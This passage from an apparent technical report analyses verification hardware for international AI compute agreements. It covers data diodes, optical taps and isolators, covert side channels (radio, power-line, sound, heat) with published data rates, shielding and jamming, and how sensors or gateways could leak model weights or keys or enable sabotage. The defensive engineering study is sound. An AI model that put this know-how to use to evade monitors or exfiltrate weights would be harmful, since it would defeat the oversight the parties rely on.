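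Even these devices are one-way only under certain conditions. The Fort Fox's input port sends some light back to the sender to establish a connection. If someone on the receiving side could switch the diode's power on and off, that light would go on and off too, and the sender could read a message in it. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that the receiving network cannot control.

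The Arbit diode sends no light back, but it draws its power from the receiving computer. A photodiode is built much like a light-emitting diode, and some types glow faintly if current flows through them opposite to the normal direction. An abnormal power supply might cause this, and one of Arbit's conditions is a supply within 5 per cent of 3.3 volts. At the sending end, many laser modules contain a small photodiode that monitors the laser's brightness, so an inspector who wants to confirm that a sender has no receiver must also check for this photodiode.

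### Which way should the diode point?

A diode that points outwards, from the sensor to the verifier, prevents the verifier from sending commands over that fibre to change the meter's settings or trigger a hidden switch. But it does not prevent leaks, because stolen data would travel in the permitted direction along with the readings.

A diode that points inwards stops anything from leaving through it, but a command can still enter. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh give the example of police or intelligence agencies that bring intercepted telephone data into a secret network. Arbit's example of an outward diode is a nuclear plant that sends its logs to an outside analyst.

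A sensor that only reports needs an outward diode. If the verifier also wants to send questions, the parties might add an inward one, but two diodes pointing in opposite directions can form an ordinary two-way link. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh rule this out by requiring all the diodes between two networks to point the same way.

Only the prover has to trust the outward diode, so the prover can build it. The signature or authentication code on each reading still lets the verifier detect tampering. A dishonest prover could make the diode drop readings, but it could also do that by cutting the cable, and the verifier would notice the missing readings either way.

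Without acknowledgements, the meter cannot detect when a reading is lost by accident, but it could guard against such losses by sending every reading three times. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, all three will be lost for an average of one reading in a billion. The number of copies has to be fixed, because a meter that could choose between sending two and three could hide a bit in the choice.

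### Splitting the light

The two common types of passive splitter are a pair of fibres melted and stretched together until light passes between them, and a small glass chip with channels that divide the light. Cankaya and colleagues base the trust in their gateway on parts like these. A splitter has no memory or power supply, so it cannot treat one message differently from another.

Each copy of the signal is dimmer than the original. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the light, 10 dB leaves a tenth, and 30 dB leaves a thousandth. The table gives the losses for an ideal splitter, and real ones usually lose a few tenths of a decibel more.

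| Share to the live link / share to the tap | Loss on the live link | Loss on the tap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 70% / 30% | 1.5 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 90% / 10% | 0.5 dB | 10.0 dB |

However the parties divide the light, at least one branch loses 3 dB or more. If a fast link has only 2 dB to spare, no splitter can serve two identical receivers without an amplifier. An amplifier needs power and can emit light in both directions, so the parties would have to inspect another active part. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists the need for amplifiers as an open question for the fast links between AI processors. The meter's own fibre is much easier to split, because a slow receiver can collect more light for each bit.

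Some links cannot be split this way. Cankaya says that a tap on a copper cable has to turn the electrical signal into bits, which at high speeds takes complex electronics. He also considers passive taps impractical on multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, because no suitable amplifier exists for it. Splitters therefore suit the long fibres that leave a data centre better than the wiring inside a rack of AI chips, which is often copper.

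A splitter also passes light backwards. Suppose a tap uses a 50/50 splitter and the verifier's equipment behind it contains a hidden laser. Half of the laser's light would go back through the splitter towards the prover's sender. If a badly fitted connector there left a glass surface facing air, the surface would reflect about 4 per cent of that light, and half of the reflection would go out along the prover's live link.

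0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.01

If a laser were hidden in the tap receiver, one per cent of its light would leave on the prover's fibre. That light could leak the prover's traffic, because the receiver gets a copy of that traffic. To prevent this, the prover can insist on a receiver with no light source, or fit an optical isolator in front of the receiver.

### How an isolator blocks light

A simple isolator has two polarising filters at 45 degrees to each other, with a crystal in a magnetic field between them. Light moving forwards passes the first filter, and the crystal rotates its polarisation by 45 degrees to line up with the second. When light moving backwards passes the second filter, the crystal rotates its polarisation another 45 degrees in the same direction, rather than undoing the first rotation. The light therefore reaches the first filter polarised at 90 degrees to it and cannot pass.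 Fibre links often use a more elaborate isolator that accepts light of any polarisation.

If the crystal rotates the light by an angle θ, the fraction of backward light that gets through both filters is:

cos²(45° + θ)

The isolator blocks all backward light only when the rotation angle θ is exactly 45 degrees, and θ depends on the wavelength. At a wavelength where the crystal rotates light by only 35 degrees, about 3 per cent gets through. An attacker could therefore choose a wavelength for which the isolator was not designed. Removing the magnet would be worse, because half of the light would get through with no rotation. The prover needs to add a filter that blocks all wavelengths outside the isolator's range, and to protect both parts from tampering.

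The verifier has its own reason to want such a filter. Some splitters, especially the melted-fibre type, divide different wavelengths in different proportions. A cheating prover could therefore send forbidden traffic at a wavelength that the splitter directs almost entirely to the live link rather than the tap. A filter before the splitter would block that traffic.

Even at the right wavelength, a typical isolator lets through about a thousandth of the backward light, and it weakens the forward signal by around 0.5 dB. With a one-milliwatt hidden laser in the tap, the isolator would cut the light leaving on the live link from 10 microwatts to 10 nanowatts. A second isolator would cut it to 10 picowatts, but at a common fibre wavelength that is still about 66 million photons per second. The prover's own signal would make these photons hard to detect, but a specially built detector might still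 pick up a slow message.

An isolator therefore puts a measured bound on backward light, while a receiver with no light source removes the hidden laser. The prover can use both. Isolators also work in series, so each party can supply one. Backward light has to get through both, so each party needs to trust only its own.

### Rebuilding the signal

None of these parts stops the sensor from hiding a second message in its outgoing light. An ordinary receiver measures only brightness, so it would miss a message in the light's polarisation or phase (the position of its waves). Instead of looking for every such trick, the prover can absorb the sensor's light and send a new signal in its place:

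1. A detector turns the light into an electrical signal.
2. A circuit decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1 and stores it.
3. The circuit checks that the message has the agreed length and format.
4. At a fixed time, the prover's own laser sends the stored bits to the verifier.

Only the stored bits reach the verifier, not the original light's polarisation, phase, wavelength or small changes in brightness. Storing the bits is essential because a detector wired directly to a laser could copy changes in brightness and timing. The Fort Fox diode, for example, passes on everything it receives without interpreting it, so the prover should not rely on a diode to hide when a message was sent.

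Releasing messages on a schedule removes the information in their exact timing, but not necessarily in their number or order. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a gateway that collected packets and released them every 10 milliseconds could handle up to 625,000 small packets per release on a fast link. A prover could smuggle out forbidden results by choosing how many packets to send in each release, which would convey about 19 bits per release, or 1,900 bits per second.

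The order of the packets can carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can go out in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of packets from each connection and the order of the connections. The prover's main remaining way to signal would then be opening and closing connections.

The hourly meter is much simpler because it sends one message of fixed length at a fixed time. It could still leak data by skipping a message. If the agreement tolerates one missed reading per week, the gap can fall in any of 168 hours or not occur at all, which conveys about 7.4 bits. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 35 weeks. Rebuilding the signal also does not remove secrets hidden in the reading itself.

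The verifier may worry that the prover's circuit changes the messages. Cankaya and colleagues put a splitter after the prover's laser and return one copy of the signal to the verifier's device inside the facility. The device compares this copy with what it sent. The outgoing branch of the splitter also needs an isolator. Without one, the verifier could send light back along the fibre, and a reflection could deliver a command to the device.

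In this arrangement, the prover relies on its own detector, circuit and laser, not the verifier's chip, to keep hidden signals out of the light. The prover still has to trust some electronics, but it can choose whose to use.

### What the certificates cover

Manufacturers often have data diodes evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the developer's claims about the product and the conditions for them, and a laboratory checks the product against it. Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and the highest requires a formally verified design as well as tests.

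BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, certified the Arbit diode at EAL7 after the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated it. The certificate is valid until February 2031 and covers one claim, that information entering the output port cannot leave through the input port. The claim depends on a competent installer, the correct power supply and physical protection of the device. BSI gives no warranty, recommends regular reassessment for users who need current results, and can revoke the certificate if someone finds a serious flaw.

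In its announcement of the new certificate, Arbit Cyber Defence Systems advertises one-way transfer "with no covert channels". But the certified claim covers only the reverse direction. A sensor could still send a hidden message forwards through a diode that worked perfectly.

The conditions attached to a data diode's certification or approval matter as much as the security claim itself. A 2010 certification report for an earlier Fox diode, quoted in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, leaves one possible attack out of scope because the diode's surroundings were supposed to prevent it. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* (2026) allows the Arbit diode to handle information up to NATO's highest classification, but still requires a separate security review of every installation. It also advises users to run any other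 services on separate hardware.

Rival states would probably put little trust in a certificate. Even the European countries that have agreed to recognise one another's certificates accept this one only up to EAL4, and the wider international agreement covers it only up to EAL2. The certificate also applies to a version of the product, so it cannot show that a particular unit is genuine. Arbit addresses this by handing over each diode in person, which helps only a buyer who trusts Arbit and its couriers.

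As of 2015, nobody had publicly reported an attacker getting two-way traffic through a hardware data diode, but many diodes protect secret networks, whose owners would be unlikely to publicise a failure. The better-documented risk is that people add a return path because they need one. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump lets limited acknowledgements travel back, which reopens a timing channel if an attacker controls both sides. The Singaporean company ST Engineering combines several diodes with software to support two-way web services. Some German firms sell "logical" diodes, in which a small operating-system kernel enforces the one-way rule. Security in all these products again depends at least partly on software.

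### Is glass easier to inspect than a chip?

A splitter is far easier to test than a chip because it has no memory in which to hide a trigger. Its behaviour depends on a few physical quantities, such as wavelength, polarisation and brightness. An inspector could measure a three-port splitter at 5,000 wavelengths and four polarisations, sending light between its ports in all six possible ways. At one measurement per second, the 120,000 measurements would take about 33 hours, compared with the 585,000 years needed to try every 64-bit trigger on a chip.

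These measurements prove little if the splitter's casing also contains a chip, which could draw a small amount of power from the light. But the inspector only has to establish that no chip is there, and an ordinary X-ray can help to do that. The parties can also agree that either side may remove a splitter or isolator at any time, fit a spare, and cut the old one open in a laboratory. The parts are simple and replaceable, so the parties can do this often.

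Data diodes and re-emission circuits are harder to inspect than passive parts because they contain electronics. To send an hourly reading, the prover could build them from a light-emitting diode, a photodiode and a small fixed circuit. Receivers for the fastest fibre links need a complex signal processor to turn light into bits, so the prover would again depend on an advanced chip, though one it chose itself. Building a complete gateway for an AI data centre from these parts is therefore a much larger task than protecting a meter.

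Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the diode is the only connection between the two networks. This may be the hardest condition to check, and it lies outside the optical parts. To confirm it for a sensor, inspectors have to examine its case, its power cable and the room around it, and account for signals that need no cable.

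## How much could escape by radio, sound or power lines?

Every working electronic device gives off heat and faint radio waves and causes small disturbances on its power cable. Many also make sound. A sensor whose only data link is a one-way fibre could still send out secrets by varying any of these. The verifier would need a receiver within range, perhaps in a van outside the fence, in an inspector's bag or in another of its own sensors.

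Researchers have mostly studied this problem on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside world. In a typical experiment, a program on an ordinary computer with no added transmitter changes how hard some part of the machine works, and a nearby receiver picks up the effect.

### What researchers have measured

Radio channels have reached the highest speeds. In *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used the radio signal from a computer's memory to send up to 300,000 bits per second. Their channel also worked through a wall 15 centimetres thick. In *When LoRa Meets EMR* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues traded speed for range, sending 1.25 bits per second from a computer's memory across 137 metres outdoors. Their indoor range of 250 metres is an estimate based on measurements over much shorter distances.

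Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, made a video cable send signals that ordinary LoRa equipment could receive. LoRa is a long-range radio system that many companies use for low-power devices such as environmental sensors, so an attacker might be able to use a receiver that someone else has already installed near the site.

Power cables can carry messages too. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied the workload of a desktop computer so that the current it drew carried data. Their receiver was a ring clamped around the cable, like that of a clamp-on power meter. It received 1,000 bits per second on the computer's own cable, but only 10 at the main electrical panel, where other equipment added noise. The signals stayed below 24 kilohertz. American limits on this kind of emission start at 150 kilohertz or higher, so a computer that complies with them could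 still leak data this way.

Other experiments used a hard drive's indicator light (*LED-it-GO*, 2017), sound from a computer's power supply (*POWER-SUPPLaY*, 2020) and the switching of power to a USB port (*SPECTER*, 2026). The slowest, *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015), used heat, warming one computer so that the built-in thermometers of the computer beside it could detect the change.

| Medium | Sender | Highest rate | Distance | Source |
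|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Computer memory | 300,000 bits per second | 6 m | Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio | Video cable | 21,600 bits per second | 87.5 m | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio | Computer memory | 14 bits per second | 137 m | Shen and colleagues |
| Light | Hard-drive indicator | 4,000 bits per second | line of sight | *LED-it-GO* |
| Power line | Desktop computer | 1,000 bits per second | the computer's own cable | Guri and colleagues |
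| Sound | Power supply | 40 bits per second | 1 m | *POWER-SUPPLaY* |
| USB power | USB port | 1 bit per second | attached device | *SPECTER* |
| Heat | Desktop computer | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | Guri |

The radio rows combine the best rate with the best distance, which did not always come from the same test.

### Purpose-built transmitters

A prover should not treat these rates as upper limits. The fastest radio channel in *LED-it-GO*'s 2017 comparison carried 4,800 bits per second, and Zhan and colleagues reported one about 60 times faster five years later. A hostile manufacturer could also build a real transmitter into a sensor.

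The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, collects data rates for purpose-built equipment in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The paper cites experiments in which ultrasound carried 800,000 bits per second across 0.7 metres of air, and more than 17 million through about six centimetres of steel. Power-line modems, which people use at home to extend their internet connection, carry millions of bits per second.

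Pipes can carry sound a long way. The US Department of Energy (2019) describes a system that sent images along 170 centimetres of steel pipe at 2,000 bits per second. Heifetz, Shribak and colleagues (2021) proposed using existing pipes to carry data through barriers such as the containment wall of a nuclear plant. A spy could use a data centre's cooling pipes in the same way. MIRI estimates that an electrical signal could also carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second through two metres of cooling water, but nobody has checked this figure independently.

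### A limit for any transmitter

The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel, however cleverly the sender encodes the message:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the channel's bandwidth (the width of its frequency range in hertz), *S* is the signal power at the receiver, and *N* is the noise power there.

MIRI uses the example of a signal with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz that is 62 decibels weaker than the noise. Its power is then 10^−6.2, or about 0.00000063, of the noise power:

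C = 1,000,000,000 × log₂(1 + 0.00000063) ≈ 910 bits per second

The receiver can recover a message this faint because it has a billion hertz of bandwidth to work with.

For very weak signals, the formula simplifies to about 1.44 × *B* × *S*/*N*, so weakening the signal by another 10 decibels cuts the capacity to a tenth. At the same bandwidth, limiting the leak to 1 bit per second would require the signal to be 92 decibels below the noise. Limiting the leak to 192 bits per day, the most that the agreed readings of an hourly 8-bit meter can carry, would require the signal to be 118 decibels below the noise.

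If noise is spread evenly across frequencies, a wider bandwidth also lets in more noise. The number of bits that can get through then depends on how much energy reaches the receiver compared with the noise at each frequency. A hidden transmitter would therefore gain nothing by storing energy for a week and sending it in one burst.

The formula covers one channel at a time, so the prover has to add up the limits for radio, sound, power cables and every other channel. The prover also has to know the strongest signal the device could send through each one.

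### Shielding and emission tests

The prover can weaken radio signals by enclosing the device in metal. MIRI calculates that at 800 megahertz, a frequency that Zhan and colleagues used, steel weakens a signal by about 9 decibels every 7 micrometres. A one-millimetre sheet would therefore weaken it by more than 1,200 decibels. In practice, most leakage comes through gaps around doors, vents and cables.

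Slowly changing magnetic fields can get through metal. MIRI cites a channel that sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. Zhan and colleagues list its error rate as 30 per cent, which would leave a capacity of about 5 bits per second if the errors were random. That is enough to leak a short secret. *BeatCoin* (2018) concluded that such channels could leak a cryptocurrency wallet's private key from inside a cage within minutes.

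TEMPEST is the American and NATO programme of standards for limiting what outsiders can learn from a device's emissions. Many of its detailed limits are classified. Shen and colleagues quote one public requirement, that an enclosure must weaken signals by at least 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some existing enclosures achieve that reduction between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz.

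Weaker shields can still let data out. Shen and colleagues put a server in a cage of thick aluminium foil, which weakened its signal by about 70 decibels, and placed a receiver in other rooms behind concrete walls. The cage blocked the signal completely in some places and slowed the transmission in others, but elsewhere the receiver still got more than 8.6 bits per second, enough to receive a 256-bit key in half a minute.

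Even with 100 decibels of shielding, the prover could not rule out a leak in theory. Shen and colleagues note that the signal from ordinary computer memory is typically about 15 decibels above the noise, so this shielding would leave it 85 decibels below the noise. With a bandwidth of 1 megahertz, that signal could carry at most about 390 bits per day by the Shannon-Hartley formula. A real receiver would probably recover much less.

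A hidden switch can defeat a test of the device's own emissions, so the prover should test the enclosure instead. An inspector puts a strong transmitter inside and measures how much of its signal gets out at each frequency. The result holds only while the enclosure stays in good condition. Two rival states would also have to agree on a public test, since neither is likely to show the other its classified limits.

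### Filters, noise and listening

A power cable that enters the enclosure needs a filter that lets through the mains current, which alternates at 50 or 60 hertz. Commercial filters usually also pass signals of up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that if a filter passes a band of 10 kilohertz and the hidden signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. The power-line signals that Guri and colleagues used were partly in this range.

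Jamming lowers the channel's capacity by adding noise. Shen and colleagues object that a jammer would have to cover frequencies reserved for licensed users, which would break radio regulations and disrupt other people's equipment. MIRI suggests putting the jammer inside a metal enclosure, which would contain most of its noise.

A jammer in the same sealed box as the hidden transmitter may make little difference to a receiver outside, because the box weakens the noise as much as the signal. The jammer works better between two layers of shielding, where the inner layer weakens only the signal.

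The defender can also listen for forbidden signals. Shen and colleagues tested two detectors, and the better one missed more than half of the signals once they were weakened by more than 22 decibels. The intended receiver could read signals weakened by 78 decibels because it had a secret pattern that the detectors lacked. They simulated this weakening by adding noise to a recording. But a defender can put an antenna next to the suspect device, inside the shield, where the signal is strongest.

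A facility can both jam radio signals and listen for them. MIRI suggests either pausing the jammer at moments the attacker cannot predict, or subtracting the jammer's known noise from what the antenna receives. It cites ordinary radios that reduced their own noise by 39 decibels through subtraction.

### The MIRI survey's kilobit target

MIRI's survey, published on 29 May 2026, addresses the verifier's fears. In its scenario, a prover agrees to network taps on its AI chips and then tries to get data past them, possibly with hardware hidden inside the servers. The prover is a covert adversary, meaning it stops if it expects to be caught.

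The survey's target is to limit leaks to a few thousand bits per second, not to prevent them entirely. That rate is far too slow for most ways of splitting a training run between groups of chips. At 5,000 bits per second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The survey leaves out heat and magnetic fields because they carry data too slowly to matter for this target.

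The example design encloses each group of eight server racks in sheet metal, with more sheets between the racks. It also adds jammers, antennas, and filters on the power cables. Air gaps and soft mounts stop vibrations from passing between racks. The cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank. This interrupts sound and electrical signals in the water and would expose a fibre hidden in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled up through the floor.

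MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the $32 million it assumes the racks cost. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

These conclusions rest on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system. MIRI recommends that the parties build a prototype and let experts attack it before they rely on the design. MIRI also makes the strong claim that it can list every physical channel, and it invites readers to find omissions.

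### When the sensor is the suspect

MIRI assumes that the network taps are trustworthy or that someone is monitoring them. If the prover suspects the verifier's sensor, the roles are reversed, and the prover has to contain a small device in a building it controls. Nobody appears to have published a comparable design for this case.

The kilobit target is much too high to protect an encryption key. At 5,000 bits per second, a sensor could send a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an attacker who has already copied encrypted backups of a model's weights and only needs to steal the key that opens them. The slow channels that MIRI leaves out therefore matter too. Even heat, at 8 bits per hour, could carry a 256-bit key in 32 hours.

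Detecting a leak is also less useful when the secret is a key, because the prover cannot take back a leaked key, whereas a single detection can end a scheme to smuggle out training data over several months.

But a small sensor is far easier to enclose than a group of server racks. MIRI's enclosures need large openings for cooling air, water and thick power cables, while a simple meter could sit in a sealed metal box with one fibre and a little power. The prover can choose where to put the box and limit the power available to a hidden transmitter.

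A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. A hidden transmitter sends at 1 gigahertz to a simple antenna 100 metres away, with only air between the enclosure and the antenna. Spreading over that distance weakens the signal by about 72 decibels, on top of the loss from the shielding. The receiver has only the minimum noise that any receiver has at room temperature.

| Power of the transmitter | Total shielding | Most it could send |
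|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | 100 dB | 2,000 bits per second |
| 1 milliwatt | 100 dB | 2 bits per second |
| 1 milliwatt | 160 dB | 0.2 bits per day |

A 100-decibel enclosure, the level in the public TEMPEST requirement, would therefore not stop a purpose-built one-watt transmitter from leaking a key. The prover could achieve the limit in the last row by restricting the power and putting the box in a shielded room that adds another 60 decibels. But a dish four metres wide could collect about 1,000 times as much of the signal, which would raise that limit to nearly 200 bits per day, although the prover might notice it pointing at its building.

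A gateway is harder to contain than a meter. It needs much more power and probably a flow of cooling air, so its enclosure needs larger openings. It also handles readable traffic, so it already has access to sensitive data that it could leak.

The receiver might be much closer than the fence. If the verifier has broken into an ordinary computer or telephone in the building, the sensor could signal to that machine by sound or heat, and the machine could send the message over the internet. Two of the verifier's sensors could also signal to each other. The prover should therefore keep the sensor's box well away from other electronics and cooling pipes, and stand it on soft mounts. The prover should also search inspectors' equipment or supply equipment for them to use.

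A meter can leak a secret only after obtaining one, and it might pick one up from nearby machines. *Kraken* (2026) reports that a graphics card running a language model gives off radio signals that carry information about its work, even at some distance. This early demonstration falls far short of stealing a whole model. But if a company has adapted a public model by changing a small part of its weights, a thief needs only that part. The shield around the meter also helps here, because it weakens incoming signals as well as outgoing ones.

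The meter's ring has to stay outside the shield, around the supply cable. Malicious software on the prover's servers could send data to the meter by varying the servers' power use, as Guri and colleagues did with a desktop computer. The prover could filter the ring's output before it reaches the meter's electronics, passing the mains frequency but blocking the faster signals that Guri and colleagues used. Slower changes in power would still get through, because the meter has to measure them.

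## Could the sensor still be used for sabotage?

A state that wants to attack a data centre through a sensor needs a trigger, which starts the attack at the right time, and a means of doing harm. Shields, filters and one-way links block some triggers, but they cannot block them all, because the sensor has to receive the signal it measures. For example, the slow changes in power that a meter has to measure could also carry a command into it. The prover gets a stronger guarantee by limiting the harm that the sensor could do if someone triggered it.

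### Triggers that need no message

If the verifier's meter sends its readings out through a data diode, nobody can send commands back along the fibre, but a Trojan in the meter could still contain a timer. The simple meter with 44 bits of memory finishes a count every 4,096 seconds. With another 14 bits, it could tally the finished counts and start an attack after about two years.

The prover can defeat a timer like this by restarting the meter. If the meter has no battery and no memory that survives a power cut, every restart sets the timer back to zero. The prover could run each meter in a laboratory for two weeks, then install it and restart it weekly. Any timer short enough to go off between restarts should already have gone off in the laboratory. This works only if the prover would notice the attack in the laboratory and the Trojan doesn't also need a trigger that is absent there.

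A pattern in the power readings would be one such trigger. Imagine that a customer rents 1,000 of the data centre's chips and switches them between hard work and idleness once a minute. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site's power would rise and fall by 1.4 megawatts, or 57 steps on the 12-bit scale of a meter at a 100-megawatt site. The customer could send a 64-bit trigger in just over an hour. Other customers' work would add noise, but the customer could repeat the pattern or rent more chips. A rival state could do all this through a front company.

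A Trojan could also wait for an event that makes the facility vulnerable. If the mains supply fails, for example, the power reading drops suddenly and the data centre has only its batteries and generators left.

Network taps and gateways receive much more information than a meter does, and anyone who can send the data centre a request can put a trigger in it. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose rewrites the free fields in each packet's header but does not change the customer's text. They suggest, as a topic for later research, that a future version might reword incoming requests without changing their meaning, which could break up a hidden trigger. Rewording might also make the AI's answers worse. Encrypting the text would not solve the problem completely, since the sender would still control the number and length of the requests.

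### What each device could do

The three example devices differ greatly in their physical hold on the facility.

| Device | Connection to the facility | Worst direct effect | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp-on power meter | A ring around the supply cable, and wires that measure voltage | Short circuit, fire or explosion at the meter | Resistors, a weak power supply and a steel box |
| Passive network tap | A splitter that gives it part of the light | Stray light that disturbs the live link | An optical isolator and a receiver with no light source |
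| In-line gateway | All traffic passes through it | Delayed, altered or stopped traffic | A bypass, and a forwarding circuit that the prover builds |

The meter's ring works as a transformer, so a saboteur could try to run it backwards and disturb the supply. If the ring's coil has 1,000 turns, putting 12 volts across it would add only 0.012 volts to a cable that carries hundreds of volts. The wires that measure voltage are more dangerous because they touch live metal. The prover can put a one-megaohm resistor in each wire, outside the verifier's box. On a 400-volt supply, a short circuit inside the meter would then draw less than half a milliamp.

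The prover can also limit the energy available to the meter. A meter that receives 1 watt could in theory store a week's supply and release it all at once, but that would take a lithium battery weighing about a kilogram, which an X-ray would show. Limiting electricity does not protect against hidden explosives, such as those Israel put in thousands of pagers that blew up in Lebanon in September 2024, so the prover also needs to test for explosives and keep the meter in a strong steel box away from the main cables and cooling pipes.

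A passive tap cannot change or delay the prover's signal, but a laser hidden behind the splitter could send light backward through it. In the earlier example of a badly fitted connector, one per cent of that light reached the prover's live link. If the prover's laser emits 1 milliwatt and half of that continues along the live link, the hidden laser would need 50 milliwatts to match it, which a small laser can easily produce. An isolator that lets through a thousandth of the backward light raises that to 50 watts, and a laser that powerful would be hard to hide or cool. Much weaker light could still disrupt the prover's laser by shining straight into it, so the isolator is worth fitting even with good connectors.

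The tap could also cause harm indirectly by leaking data, so preventing leaks is part of preventing sabotage. If it copied and leaked an administrator's password, an attacker could log in and shut down the data centre without using the tap again.

The gateway offers by far the greatest opportunity for sabotage because it can cause damage through its normal function of receiving and forwarding packets.

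### Reducing the gateway's hold

The prover can make it harder for a gateway to alter traffic by encrypting the data so that the receiver rejects any changed message. A hostile gateway could then stop a message but not rewrite it. Cankaya and colleagues allow for encrypted traffic inside the data centre. Their gateway would hash the encrypted data, and the prover would store the keys so that an auditor could decrypt it later.

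However, a dishonest prover could then hide messages in its choice of keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys with a coin-flip protocol, as is done for the random numbers in packet headers. Both parties' devices have those numbers. If the verifier's device also had the keys, a Trojan with access to the traffic could use them to forge messages.

A better protection is for the prover to build the part that forwards the traffic. The verifier does not need to build it, because it can use a splitter to check that each packet leaving the gateway follows the rules. The verifier's own electronics could then interfere with the traffic little more than a passive tap could. However, the verifier would discover a forbidden message only after it had left. If each packet needed the verifier's approval before leaving, the verifier could again block all traffic.

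The verifier's device could also stop traffic by withholding its share of the random numbers. Cankaya and colleagues have the devices produce these numbers in bulk beforehand, mainly to avoid delays, but a stockpile would also protect the prover. If a site opened a million connections per second and each needed 48 random bits, a day's supply would be about 520 gigabytes, which would fit on a single drive. The prover would then have a day to replace the device or negotiate.

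### What should happen when a gateway fails?

Even a gateway that nobody has tampered with will sometimes break. Engineers can fit an optical bypass switch, which sends the light around the gateway if the power fails. The switch needs electricity to keep the gateway in the path, so it moves to the bypass position by itself.

A Trojan might discard packets while the gateway stayed on and appeared to work. The prover should therefore control the switch itself and regularly send test messages through the gateway. It can use the same messages to measure the delay. Cankaya and colleagues expect their gateway to deliberately add 10 to 100 milliseconds to hide the timing of packets, so the agreement would have to set a maximum delay. Otherwise a Trojan could gradually slow the service down.

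The verifier has a strong reason to object to a plain bypass, because a dishonest prover could cut the gateway's power whenever it had something to smuggle out. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could send out a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. The verifier would prefer all traffic to stop when the gateway does, but then a single Trojan could shut down the data centre.

The parties could compromise by routing the bypass through a second gateway. If both gateways came from the same batch, they might contain the same Trojan and fail together, so the prover would want to build the spare. A cheaper option is a bypass with a passive tap, which would still let the verifier collect hashes but would not remove hidden messages from the packets. The agreement could limit how long such a bypass may last, which would also limit how much data the prover has to keep for later checks. An hour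 of traffic at full speed is 45 terabytes.

### Power, isolation and control

The prover should supply the sensor's power through a separate fuse, so that a short circuit in the sensor cannot affect anything else. Supplying the power also gives the prover an off switch that no Trojan can disable. The verifier would see a gap in the readings each time the prover switched the sensor off. A gap could hide a violation, so the parties would have to agree on how many gaps to allow and when an inspector may visit.

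Nuclear power plants already use similar methods to give outsiders data without giving them control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 (2010) describes sorting a plant's computers into security levels and letting data flow only outwards from the two most protected levels. The American standard IEEE 603 requires that a failure in an outside system cannot stop a plant's safety systems from working, and it counts any device that isolates the two as part of the safety system. In a data centre, the same rule would make the prover responsible for every fuse, resistor and optical isolator between its equipment and the sensor.

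The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras, seals and radiation detectors in working nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its model agreement of 1972 requires inspectors to avoid hampering a plant's operation or affecting its safety. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff to do so, and must ask the operator for anything they need done. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to sensors by giving them no way to command the prover's machines. A request to restart a server, for example, would go to a person who could refuse it.

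The IAEA sometimes shares an instrument with a plant's operator. This saves money and avoids installing two devices in a cramped or radioactive place, but the IAEA must still be able to confirm that the data is genuine and reach its own conclusions. Sharing also exposes the operator's controls to false readings. A prover that had to share a power meter could build the meter itself and split its signal, sending one copy to its control system and the other to the verifier's authentication device. An isolator on the verifier's branch would prevent the verifier's device from affecting the signal to the control system.

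If the verifier builds the sensor, Biba's rules would keep all its readings out of the facility's control systems. Engineers may find it hard to follow those rules for years when a working meter is already in place, so the prover could run the meter's output cable directly to the verifier, with no socket for the prover's own equipment.

Designing a sensor to enforce the rules as well would deliberately break this separation. For example, two states might want a device that switches off AI chips as soon as it detects forbidden training. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Without such a safeguard, a false reading would be enough to shut down the prover's chips.

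### Wrongful accusations

Even a meter with no control over the facility can harm the prover by making it look guilty. If a meter reported enough extra power to run 4,000 chips for two months, the verifier might conclude that the prover was secretly training a model, and impose sanctions or leave the agreement. A state that wanted an excuse to do either could plant a Trojan that raised the readings.

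Unintentional errors can cause the same trouble. Suppose the verifier has 1,000 hourly meters and raises an alarm if a reading is too far above the prover's declaration. If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm level of three standard deviations (a measure of their spread) would produce nearly 12,000 false alarms a year. Five standard deviations would produce only two or three, but the verifier would miss more small violations. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

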